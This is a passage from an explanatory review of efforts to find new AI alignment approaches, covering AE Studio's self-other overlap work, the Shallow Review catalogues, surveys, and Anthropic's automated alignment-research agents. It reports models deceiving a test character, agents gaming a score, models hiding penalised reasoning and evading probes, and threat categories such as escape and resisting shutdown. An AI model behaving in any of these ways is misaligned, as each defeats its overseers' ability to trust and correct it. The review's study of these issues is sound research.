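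He first blamed his recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who could generate their own ideas and cope with working alone.

Shimi also changed his mind about what to teach the participants. When he announced Refine, he warned that knowing the field could limit which ideas seemed worth proposing. Afterwards he wished he had started with a broad tour of existing research and included more exercises in finding flaws. Five participants are too few to show which view is right. He did not run another group, partly because he had come to doubt the aim itself. He wrote that training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to somebody else.

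### AE Studio's neglected approaches

AE Studio, a software and consulting company, looks for overlooked ideas and gives the researchers behind them engineers and computing power. Trent Hodgeson posted its agenda in December 2023. AE Studio describes its strategy as trying many ideas, each with only a small chance of success. It prefers methods that make AI more capable as well as safer, because companies would have a reason to keep using them. In Christiano's terms, these methods have a negative alignment tax. This preference disfavours neglected ideas that would make AI safer but less capable or more expensive to build. An outside catalogue, Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, lists about 15 full-time staff on the team.

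The approach most closely tied to the agenda is *self-other overlap*. It is based on findings that people's brains respond in partly similar ways to their own experiences and those of others, and that this overlap is greater in unusually altruistic people. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to process statements about themselves and about others more similarly, in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model or a man called Bob wanted to steal an item and needed a room recommended. Training reduced the average squared difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts.

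In the test, Bob is a burglar who asks which room holds an expensive object that the model also wants to steal. Sending him to the room with a cheap one counts as deception. The table shows how often each model deceived him before and after training and in two scenarios with different stories.

| Model | Burglar scenario | Treasure hunt | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 99.7% | 98.8% → 59.2% |
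| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 6.6% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% → 2.7% | 99.6% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |

Simply asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. After training, the two larger models did slightly worse on a general test of ability, and all three still usually identified where Bob believed an object was when it was not where he had seen it.

The results are striking, but the training prompts were close to the main test. A model could pass that test by learning to name the room with the valuable object, without becoming more honest in general. The larger models' success in the other two scenarios is better evidence, although those also involve choosing whether to mislead Bob. Critics have made the more basic objection that an AI needs to distinguish itself from other people to be useful. For example, if someone asks for a sandwich, the AI should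 not make one for itself. Another critic expects a very capable AI to notice what the training did and perhaps undo it.

AE Studio's later work includes GRAM, a method developed with Anthropic and described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a spotlight paper at the machine learning conference ICML. GRAM adds separate groups of neurons to a model for subjects such as virology. When the model trains on virology texts, only the virology neurons change, so developers can later delete them and remove most of that knowledge. With four subjects, one training run produces a model with 16 possible configurations.

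Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that removing a subject with GRAM worked about as well as leaving it out of the training data, in models of up to 5 billion weights. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its released models and isn't sure that it will. GRAM usefully limits what people can do with a model, but it doesn't make the model pursue what its designers intend. It also builds on earlier work at Anthropic, so its success is weak evidence about whether overlooked alignment approaches tend to work. Estimating that would also require knowing how many ideas AE Studio tried and dropped.

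### Whether more people means more ideas

Funding many projects helps most if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a funder supports 50 projects, each with a 2% chance of success. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If they are instead based on five independent ideas, with ten versions of each that succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

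In 2022, Wentworth argued against people who wanted to fund nearly everyone willing to try alignment research. They compared it to venture capital, where investors make many bets because they can't identify the few great successes in advance. Wentworth replied that the bets would not be independent, because most newcomers start with the same few bad ideas. He guessed that about 75% of those from machine learning first suggest training an AI to help align AI, for example by interpreting another model or finding problems in its plans. Newcomers with a more theoretical background tend to reinvent methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour, as he did when he started. He thought most people needed about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful, but that practice in attacking their own plans could shorten this a lot.

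He called these impressions subjective and tentative, and the 75% did not come from a survey. Hubinger disagreed that the ideas were bad, and thought they were reasonable directions but entire research topics rather than solutions. If he is right, two newcomers who both want AI to help with alignment may still be pursuing different approaches, as debate and amplification are.

An idea can be common because it is easy to think of, given what people have read and which tools they know, but it might also work. Wentworth listed training on human feedback among the ideas of people who knew even less about alignment, yet RLHF is now standard. Established researchers liked the idea of AI assistance too, as Hubinger's list shows. By August 2026, Anthropic had AI agents whose best method for reducing deception did better than experienced researchers' ideas. Wentworth's argument is still a good reason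 not to count a hundred people with the same first idea as a hundred separate searches.

Wentworth had participants in the programme he taught practise predicting what he would say about a proposal, so that they could criticise their own ideas when he wasn't there. He thought the programme as a whole saved a typical participant about three years. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, worried about the exercise because he suspected that the field had suffered on balance from people learning to imitate Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, and then thinking in a crude version of his terms. Wentworth answered that participants kept the imitation separate from their own views. Some told him they had predicted his disagreement, but evidently still held their own opinion. He admitted that this was not quite direct evidence.

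### Open calls, narrow calls and missing follow-up

The open AI Alignment Prize rewarded a wider range of subjects than the Alignment Awards, but many of its winners already worked on alignment, so the range may only reflect what the field was already studying. The Alignment Awards' narrower scope made it easier for entries to build on each other. Snyder's theorem, for instance, applies to any solution to the shutdown problem, including Thornley's and Nelson's. Nobody has run an open and a narrow call at the same time with similar money and entrants, so these differences could have other causes.

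ARC specified both the problem and the kind of answer it wanted, which let it sort most of the ELK entries into families. The Alignment Awards organisers specified the problems but accepted theorems, examples and definitions, which are harder to sort. They published the winning entries but no breakdown of the other hundred or so. The AI Alignment Prize's results don't group its losing entries either, so neither prize's results show how often an idea recurred.

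Later outcomes are just as hard to trace, because neither contest's results include a follow-up on what entrants did next. Both contests were meant to encourage new work, and the Alignment Awards organisers particularly wanted to find new researchers. One organiser of the AI Alignment Prize promised to write up the lessons within a month and asked readers to pester him if he didn't. Several did, and one eventually said he had looked for the write-up without success and asked whether it had ever appeared.

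According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI normally pays researchers each month only after they report on agreed milestones. AISI will learn from these reports how the 60 funded projects are going, but not what became of the more than 700 proposals it turned down.

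## Catalogues of current research and what researchers say is missing

Catalogues of alignment research are attempts to list what people are already working on, and surveys collect researchers' opinions on how much that work leaves out. Neither produces new approaches directly, but both could help people find areas that few have explored.

### How the Shallow Review works

The Shallow Review is an annual catalogue of technical AI safety research, first published in 2023. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third edition and covers the year to 30 November 2025. Arb calls it shallow because its staff aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

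According to the review's *Methodology*, Arb gathered every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and every post on the Alignment Forum. It added links from conferences, Twitter and other people's lists. A language model filtered more than 3,000 links and assigned them to topics, but it systematically left things out, so people rechecked the links by hand. The review includes about 800 of them. Arb then asked 50 safety researchers to check the parts closest to their own work.

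Arb organises the catalogue by research agenda, which it defines loosely as work with similar methods, similar aims or the same people behind it. For each agenda, Arb tries to record a summary, how the work is supposed to make AI safer, some of the people involved, the funders, any critiques, the number of full-time workers and the year's publications. It also guesses which standard alignment problems the agenda could help with, and whether the agenda assumes that alignment will be fairly easy, hard or as hard as possible. The entry for unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model, lists 18 publications, 10 to 50 full-time workers and one critique, a paper arguing that existing tests of unlearning are inconclusive.

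The LessWrong version of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 74 agendas in seven categories. The table shows the number of agendas and publications in each category. A few publications appear more than once.

| Category | What it covers | Agendas | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety | Changing or monitoring a model's behaviour, mostly without examining its internals | 25 | 222 |
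| White-box safety | Interpretability | 14 | 202 |
| Evals | Testing what models can do and how they tend to behave | 12 | 183 |
| Theory | Mathematics and concepts for understanding advanced AI | 9 | 65 |
| Multi-agent first | Aligning several AIs, or aligning AI with people who disagree | 6 | 62 |
| Make AI solve it | Using AI to supervise or explain AI, including debate | 5 | 25 |
| Safety by construction | Designing systems whose outputs come with some assurance of safety, including Scientist AI | 3 | 13 |

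Half of the publications are about interpretability or evals. Evals measure a model's behaviour but don't change it, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) describes them as arguably not safety work, though a useful input to it. Therefore, 74 is too high a count of alignment approaches.

It is also too low, because some agendas contain many approaches. The 2024 edition puts RLHF, DPO, RLAIF and several other training methods into one entry called "iterative alignment", with an estimated 1,000 or more full-time workers. Another entry, on the brain circuits behind human social instincts, has one full-time worker.

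### What changed between editions

The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb says it searched harder and the field has grown by around 20% a year. That growth alone would have raised the 2024 count to only about 360, so most of the 2025 increase probably came from searching harder.

Arb also reorganised the catalogue for the 2025 edition, which mostly groups work by type of solution. Earlier editions separated work on understanding models from work on controlling them and named many entries after a person or organisation. The table shows how these changes affected some lines of research.

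| Line of research | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models by training on their outputs | Prosaic alignment | Iterative alignment | Iterative alignment, split by stage of training |
| ARC's work after ELK | ARC Theory | Formalizing heuristic arguments | Heuristic explanations |
| Proofs that an AI's actions are safe | Two separate entries | Guaranteed safe AI | Guaranteed-Safe AI |
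| Brain circuits behind social instincts | Social-instinct AGI | Social-instinct AGI | Brainlike-AGI Safety |
| Overseeing a model's written reasoning | Externalised reasoning oversight | No public outputs, apart from a related one-person agenda | Chain of thought monitoring |
| AI that partly imitates human reasoning | Cognitive Emulation | Cognitive Software | No public outputs |
| A goal for AI written entirely in mathematics | Question-answer counterfactual intervals | Same name | No entry |
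| Narrow bad training that makes a model behave badly in general | No entry | No entry | Emergent misalignment |

Several of these ideas were renamed, so comparing only the headings would give the false impression that some had been abandoned and others had just been invented. For example, the compilers changed "prosaic" alignment to "iterative" alignment because they wanted a name that the people doing the work would accept.

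Some entries do seem to be new. Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting have no counterparts in the 2024 list, and emergent misalignment had 17 publications in its first year on the list. Inoculation prompting addresses the worry that a model that learns to misbehave in a small way will become more inclined to misbehave in other ways. Developers openly ask for the mild misbehaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to misbehave when nobody has asked it to. Researchers could have tried this method earlier, which suggests that the 2024 list had not exhausted even the approaches that work with ordinary language models.

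Other new headings are less informative. Arb gave multi-agent work its own category in 2025, but the 2024 edition already covered much of it under "understand cooperation".

### Problems that few agendas address

The standard problems in the review come from a 2023 list by David Dalrymple, who had won one of ARC's early ELK prizes. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), shows how many agendas could help with each of his 13 problems if they succeeded. An agenda can count towards several problems. The last column shows which problems the 2024 edition described as largely outside its scope.

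| Problem | Agendas in 2025 | Largely out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 | |
| A superintelligence could fool its human supervisors | 26 | |
| Human values are hard to specify, and small errors could be disastrous | 24 | |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 | |
| Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and protect itself | 8 | |
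| An AI in a closed system might escape | 8 | |
| An AI with a goal has reasons to resist correction or shutdown | 6 | |
| The process of making the world safe from AI should be fair | 4 | Yes |
| People may be unable to negotiate with superintelligences as equals | 3 | |
| An AI with a humanlike mind is not necessarily safe | 3 | |
| Someone else may release an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | Yes |
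| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 | Yes |
| Plans for preventing a catastrophe may be too complex for people to check | 0 | Yes |

The first three problems account for 62% of the links between agendas and problems. Four of the six problems with the lowest counts are outside the review's scope. They mostly concern how to get the whole world through the arrival of advanced AI. People in policy and strategy also study this, but the review doesn't cover their work, so these four low counts are weak evidence of neglect.

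The two remaining problems, negotiating with superintelligences and the dangers of humanlike minds, seem more likely to be neglected, but the labels are only Arb's best guesses. The compilers linked nine entries to the negotiation problem in 2024 and three in 2025. The nine included Guaranteed safe AI and activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Both are still in the 2025 catalogue, as is most of the other work, so the fall probably has more to do with labelling than with people giving up on the problem. One of the three agendas linked to humanlike minds is unlearning, whose connection to the problem is not obvious.

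Only six agendas address resistance to shutdown, but two entries devoted to it list 19 publications between them. Six would be reasonable if the technical side is mostly solved, as one critic of the Alignment Awards thought.

Dalrymple's list also reflects a particular view of what makes alignment hard. The 2024 edition didn't link iterative alignment to any of the problems, because researchers who do that work implicitly question the whole framing. A catalogue organised around the problems that RLHF researchers worry about would have different gaps.

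### What an empty category can mean

A category based on existing work is never empty, because compilers create it only after somebody has done some of that work. The table shows a zero only because Dalrymple wrote his list separately. Decomposition trees can reveal gaps for the same reason. But neither kind of catalogue will include an approach that nobody has proposed to a problem that nobody has described.

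Even a gap that the catalogue shows has several possible explanations. The compilers may have missed something. Steve Byrnes, the only person listed under social instincts in the 2023 edition, pointed out that the 2024 edition had dropped his work, and the compilers put it back. Arb admits that it mostly captures work that is easy to publish as a paper, although it tries to include early-stage ideas. It also leaves out private documents and most informal discussion, where new approaches often begin. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a catalogue that a postdoc made by hand, warns that it probably favours the areas the compiler knows best.

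An idea may also make little progress until the right technology exists. In 2023 the review included an Anthropic agenda called externalised reasoning oversight. The aim was to train models to write out their actual reasoning, then penalise reasoning that looked dangerous. The agenda had no public outputs in 2024, so someone looking for gaps might have thought it abandoned. But that autumn companies began releasing models that reason at length before they answer, and by 2025 chain of thought monitoring had 17 publications.

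In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned that penalising a model for bad reasoning, which was part of the original idea, could teach it to hide the reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. Researchers therefore had a good reason to leave that half of the agenda alone while they developed the other, but a count of publications doesn't distinguish between the two.

The review seldom explains why people stopped working on something. The last two editions each end with a "graveyard" of inactive groups but do not say what, if anything, was wrong with the groups' ideas. The 2024 graveyard includes the agent foundations team at MIRI, which had turned to policy. Other people continued that kind of research, and the 2025 edition lists 10 publications on it. Arb looked for critiques of every agenda and found that technical critiques are somewhat rare. ARC's ELK report, by contrast,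 gave a counterexample for every strategy it rejected, so later researchers can check whether each rejection still holds.

A category with many publications can contain rejected approaches too. Sparse coding, the search for combinations of neurons that each represent one concept, had 44 publications in 2025, more than any other agenda except attacking models to find their weaknesses. That same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, the main tool for this search, after disappointing results on practical tasks. The review lists these two facts under different headings.

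### Maps made by machine

People who compile a catalogue usually start with categories in mind, so an algorithm that groups texts by their content might find connections they would miss. In 2022 Jan Kirchner and colleagues tried this on a collection of alignment papers and forum posts. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. A second algorithm then sorted the texts into five clusters, which the researchers named agent alignment, tool alignment, value alignment, alignment foundations and AI governance. A "tool" here is a system, such as a language model, that turns an input into an output without acting in the world.

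The five clusters outline the field, but they are much too broad to show which approaches people have tried. Debate and amplification, for example, have no clusters of their own. The algorithm also groups whatever the researchers collect, whether or not it describes a way to align an AI, so one of the clusters is AI governance.

Arb couldn't get a useful map of the research from a language model in 2025, even though the models had improved a lot since 2022. It tried automated clustering and asked an AI to revise the categories to fit the papers, but neither worked very well, so people drew up the categories. Arb expects the field to eventually become too large for this, even with AI help.

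Using AI for smaller tasks caused problems as well. A commenter found that the entry on AE Studio's neglected approaches gave invented titles for three publications, though the links led to real work. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, with a placeholder for its web address. Arb said that people had written the review and had used language models only for limited tasks, such as extracting details from papers and final formatting. The commenter didn't know how many other entries had similar errors, which can make readers think that research exists where there is none.

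### What researchers said in 2024

A catalogue shows what researchers do, but they may know of gaps they aren't working on. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes the results of AE Studio's spring 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then predicted how the research community as a whole would answer.

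They generally did not think that current research covered the space of plausible alignment approaches well or was on track to solve alignment. Many said the same in their written answers. More than 55% agreed to some extent that alignment should draw on more disciplines, which suggests they thought some of the missing ideas might come from other fields.

Respondents were most enthusiastic about evals and interpretability. They were less enthusiastic about methods for adjusting models and preventing deception, less still about getting AI to solve the alignment problem, and least about theory. They accurately predicted each other's preferences. The 2025 catalogue likewise lists many publications on evals and interpretability and far fewer on theory. Although respondents believed that the field was missing a lot, they were most excited about areas where many people already worked.

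Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evals and interpretability because progress there is quick, easy to measure and prestigious. A less critical explanation is that respondents could rate only directions somebody was already pursuing, because the survey used the headings of the first Shallow Review. A researcher might consider interpretability the best option listed and still think a better one was missing.

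The sample limits what we can conclude from the answers. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong, so it mostly reached that forum's readers. Only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more, although 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. One commenter who started the survey found it long, with compulsory questions that didn't interest them, and doubted that the respondents were the people most readers would think of as alignment researchers. Berg and colleagues found that applying stricter criteria to the sample did not change their main results. They also released the anonymous data, so others can check how strongly respondents disagreed with the statement about coverage.

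Answers to this question are hard to interpret. One person might disagree that coverage is good because they know of three promising ideas that nobody is pursuing, while another might disagree only because alignment remains unsolved. Both would give the same answer, though the first person's reason would be much more helpful to someone looking for new approaches.

AE Studio also had an interest in the result, though that doesn't make the survey wrong. The company promotes neglected approaches, had built its research programme on the belief it was asking about, and took the answers as support for its strategy. On its website, it calls the space of plausible directions "vast and mostly unexplored" and says that talent and money go to a handful of agendas.

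The answers also date from spring 2024, before inoculation prompting or the study of emergent misalignment existed as agendas. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years. They might now think that coverage has improved, or that faster progress in AI has made the remaining gaps more serious.

### More recent views

Later exercises have asked different questions. In CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, 14 researchers responded to 14 statements on an 11-point scale and could explain their answers. Most of these researchers focus on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). CaML designed the poll to start discussion on issues important to its own work, not to cover the whole field, so the results can't update AE Studio's.

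*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a much broader statement of what experts think needs doing. It divides the development of trustworthy systems into defining what a system is for, building it, and checking that it works as specified. Any alignment approach has to go through these stages, so the list could help a researcher notice that a proposal has no method of verification. But experts may recommend more work on a subject because it is important, even if hundreds of people already study it, so a priority is not necessarily a gap in research.

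FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, brought together nearly 200 people from companies, universities, governments and safety groups in July 2026. Its account of the meeting, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), describes interpretability methods that assume the wrong structure, probes that models learn to evade, and tests whose expert graders know less than the models they grade. It concludes that the "underserved frontier" is reliability, by which it means making AI systems safe and being able to prove it.

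According to the 2024 Shallow Review, FAR.AI's own stated aim is a science of robustness. AE Studio also sees a shortage of the kind of work it does. Both organisations could be right, since people often choose work because they believe others have neglected it. But for the same reason, researchers who are asked what is missing will tend to name gaps that somebody has already started to fill.

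## AI agents that generate and test alignment methods: Anthropic, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents came up with candidate approaches, a job that contests, workshops and funding calls had all left to people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 invented training methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. Each agent had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code.

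### The task and its score

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak teacher model stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. In this experiment, the teacher had half a billion weights and the student 4 billion. The task was to judge which of two replies to the same message was better.

The score was *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which Lang and colleagues used in their debate experiments. It measures how far the student gets from the teacher's accuracy to a ceiling, as a fraction of that gap. The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that reaches 58% is less accurate than its teacher and has a PGR of −0.1.

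Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, such as training the student only on answers the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. With the illustrative figures above, these scores would correspond to accuracies of 64.6% and 79.4%.

The comparison is rough, partly because two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800. The researchers were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code for the old ones. The researchers' 0.23 is therefore a better guide to how well earlier methods do on this task than to what people could have invented in 800 hours. The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted.

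### One method, step by step

Wen and colleagues give outline code for five of the agents' methods. One of them, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It estimates the probability that each reply is the better one and trains the student on these estimates instead of the teacher's raw answers:

1. The untrained student compares each pair of replies several times, for instance with three wordings of the question and the replies in both orders. The results show which reply it favours, how strongly and how consistently.
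2. The program adds the teacher's confidence and whether the two models agree.
3. It estimates how often the teacher makes mistakes on pairs with these characteristics. There are no correct answers to check against, so the program looks for the error rates that best explain the teacher's answers, given the student's opinions.
4. It combines the student's opinion with the teacher's answer using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
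5. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. The program then uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's mistakes, and goes through the cycle again.

Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time on such pairs, the chance that A is better falls to 61%, so the student's choice of A stands. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 21%, so the teacher's choice of B replaces it.

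Statisticians have used this kind of alternating estimate, called expectation–maximisation, since the 1970s, so EM Posterior is partly a recombination of known techniques. The other four methods have more in common with it than their names suggest:

| Method | PGR | How it decides which of the teacher's answers to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | 0.93 | Compares them with a pattern in the student's internal activity that seems to track the right answer |
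| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Estimates the teacher's error rate on different kinds of pair |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | Prefers answers that match those for examples the student represents similarly |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | Starts with the answers the teacher was most confident about |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Relies most on examples that the student gets much better at during training |

All five methods try to separate the teacher's good answers from its bad ones. Although their engineering differs, they arguably belong to one family and may share a weakness. If the teacher's mistakes follow a simple pattern, the student can learn that pattern easily, and the mistakes may look as reliable as correct answers. The ELK report raised the same difficulty about human labels that are wrong in predictable ways.

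### Results on other tasks

The researchers tried two of the discovered methods on new tasks that involved judging whether mathematics solutions and pieces of code were correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. This method relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

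The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. EM Posterior had scored well below the agents' best method on the original task, although the company's announcement describes this trial as a test of their most effective method.

Wen and colleagues think EM Posterior failed because the large model barely preferred one reply to the other before training. If the student in the example above gave A a 52% chance instead of 70%, even a teacher that is right only 60% of the time would lower that to 42%, so the program would follow the teacher and correct very little. The researchers had tried only one simple way of getting the model's preference, and suspect that a better one might help.

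Methods that failed in the experiment might work elsewhere. Most methods based on reinforcement learning did badly on the small models, but the researchers think they could succeed on more capable ones. The agents log every failure, which gives later researchers a much fuller record than most contests have left. However, each entry applies only to the models and data the agents used.

### Teams with and without directions

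The researchers gave each agent a different starting direction so that the agents wouldn't all pursue the same idea. They suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, for example, and that another consider giving some training examples more weight than others. The directions were deliberately vague, and the agents had to work out the methods themselves. For comparison, the researchers also ran a team of nine agents without directions. PaperAgent, in *How 9 Parallel Claude Agents Surpassed Human Researchers in Weak‑to‑Strong Supervision*, explains that these nine agents all received the same prompt.

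To measure how varied the agents' ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families. Ten were types of method, such as filtering the data, combining several models, or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The eleventh was "other". They then calculated the *Shannon entropy* of the agents' distribution across the families at each moment:

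H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when all agents are in one family and rises as they spread more evenly over more families. If six agents are in one family, two in another and one in a third, the three terms are 0.39, 0.48 and 0.35, which add up to 1.22 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular families that would have the same entropy.

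| How nine agents are divided | Families in use | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally popular families |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each family | 9 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 3, 3 and 3 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3 |
| 6, 2 and 1 | 3 | 1.22 bits | 2.3 |
| All in the same family | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |

Without directions, the agents quickly converged on a few families of methods, particularly self-training. Wen and colleagues call this *entropy collapse*. The team with directions kept exploring a wider range, improved faster and finished with a higher score, 0.97. The undirected team reached somewhat below 0.69, which was still almost three times the human score.

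The variety in the directed team therefore came from people. Providing it took very little effort, since each direction was only a brief suggestion, but they needed to know the field well enough to name nine different starting points.

In earlier trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas for the agents in advance, and the results were much worse. Many of the ideas were again variations on self-training. Generating more ideas and having models check and debate them made the pool somewhat more varied but did not solve the problem. Many ideas also sounded well founded but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted time.

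These trials do not show whether people have to supply the directions. The pool differed from the researchers' directions in who wrote it and how specific it was, and either difference could explain the poor results. A fairer test would have Claude write nine vague directions. The trials were also preliminary, and the researchers did not repeat them at full scale.

Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence, from proposing ideas to planning, coding and running full experiments, also did worse than agents with no set procedure. Without a set procedure, the agents tended to run a quick, small-scale test of an idea's main assumption before committing to a long experiment.

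The researchers also considered using a program to keep the search varied. It would select and modify ideas by score and give neglected families of ideas extra chances. Such a program can preserve variety, but it uses only the score, so it may abandon a whole family if a promising idea fails because of one bad setting. An agent that reads the training logs can find the setting, correct it and try again.

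Entropy is a useful warning sign, but it depends on how someone sorts methods into families. CCS + Evolution Strategy uses the model's internals, confidence weighting, evolutionary search and an average over 16 trained models, so it could fit at least four of the eleven families. If all five methods in the earlier table count as one family, a team spread evenly across them would have an entropy of zero.

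### Repetition in ideas written by models

Earlier research had found that language models repeat themselves when they produce research ideas in bulk, even though their individual ideas can look original. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model write 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics in language processing. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, were left. Yet in a blind review, experts rated a selection of the model's ideas as more novel than ideas by human researchers.

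Copies of one model share its training, so running more of them does not add independent searchers the way recruiting strangers might. Human newcomers to alignment often converge on similar ideas too, but they have different educations and have read different things. A shared forum makes the agents even less independent, though it probably also helps them score well because they can build on each other's code.

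### A later experiment with human ideas

Later work casts doubt on how much distinct starting points help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. The project's 1,601 methods mostly followed the dominant technique for each behaviour. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea.

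One experiment tested how starting from these human ideas affects a team of agents. The task was to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick it into helping with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of five-agent team, seven times each. The first kind received no human idea, the second received one idea shared by all five agents, and the third received five different ideas, one for each agent.

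The teams with five ideas began with more varied methods, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for the teams that shared one idea. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3 for the eight families in this experiment. That is roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family. The human ideas did not improve the scores either. The teams without them had slightly higher final scores, but the difference was too small to mean much.

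There are several possible reasons why directions helped in April but not in August:

- The April comparison used one team of each kind, so chance may have contributed. When Chen and colleagues repeated runs of their own system, the results often varied more than the differences they were trying to measure.
- The later agents received complete proposals and could drop them after a fair trial, whereas the earlier ones received only a hint.
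- The agents in August began with a shared survey of the literature. Jailbreaks are a well-studied problem with effective known methods, so the agents had good reason to end up in the same place.
- The agents in August ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may need less help to get started.

Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. The August result is better supported because it rests on 21 runs, but it covers only one kind of bad behaviour.

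Convergence may also be a sensible response to evidence. On two of the ten behaviours, agents that had mostly trained models on good examples switched to preference methods partway through because these worked better. Across all ten, the score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run. Teams that explored more broadly did not score higher. Someone who wants one good method can therefore accept a loss of variety. But the score does not measure that loss, and testing a hundred more variations on a successful method reveals very little about which other approaches exist.

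Chen and colleagues pushed agents towards less familiar ideas in two extra runs, in which an AI judge searched the literature and blocked any method it did not consider surprising enough. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy, and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The AI judges had given the human ideas 36 and 41. Benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In a separate audit, in which an AI tries to draw out bad behaviour over a conversation, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was less safe.

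The human ideas also allowed a fairer comparison than the one in April. On all seven behaviours people chose, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. People could not test and revise their ideas, though, and the agents' result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores. For deception, the best idea from each side was essentially the same. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The agents and the researchers had drawn on overlapping literature, so their agreement is weak evidence that few other approaches exist.

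The later project also had more success with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The agent was trying to raise the model's score on this audit, and it could change only the data. This is good evidence that agents can carry out alignment training at production scale, but the agent was not searching for new methods.

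Other groups have begun similar projects. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that the alignment team at Arcadia Impact is analysing logs of its own automated research to find out how failures depend on the task, the measure of success and the researchers' instructions.

### Proposals without a score

Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. This requires a test that is quick, cheap and closely related to what people care about. The company chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has such a test, and acknowledges that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

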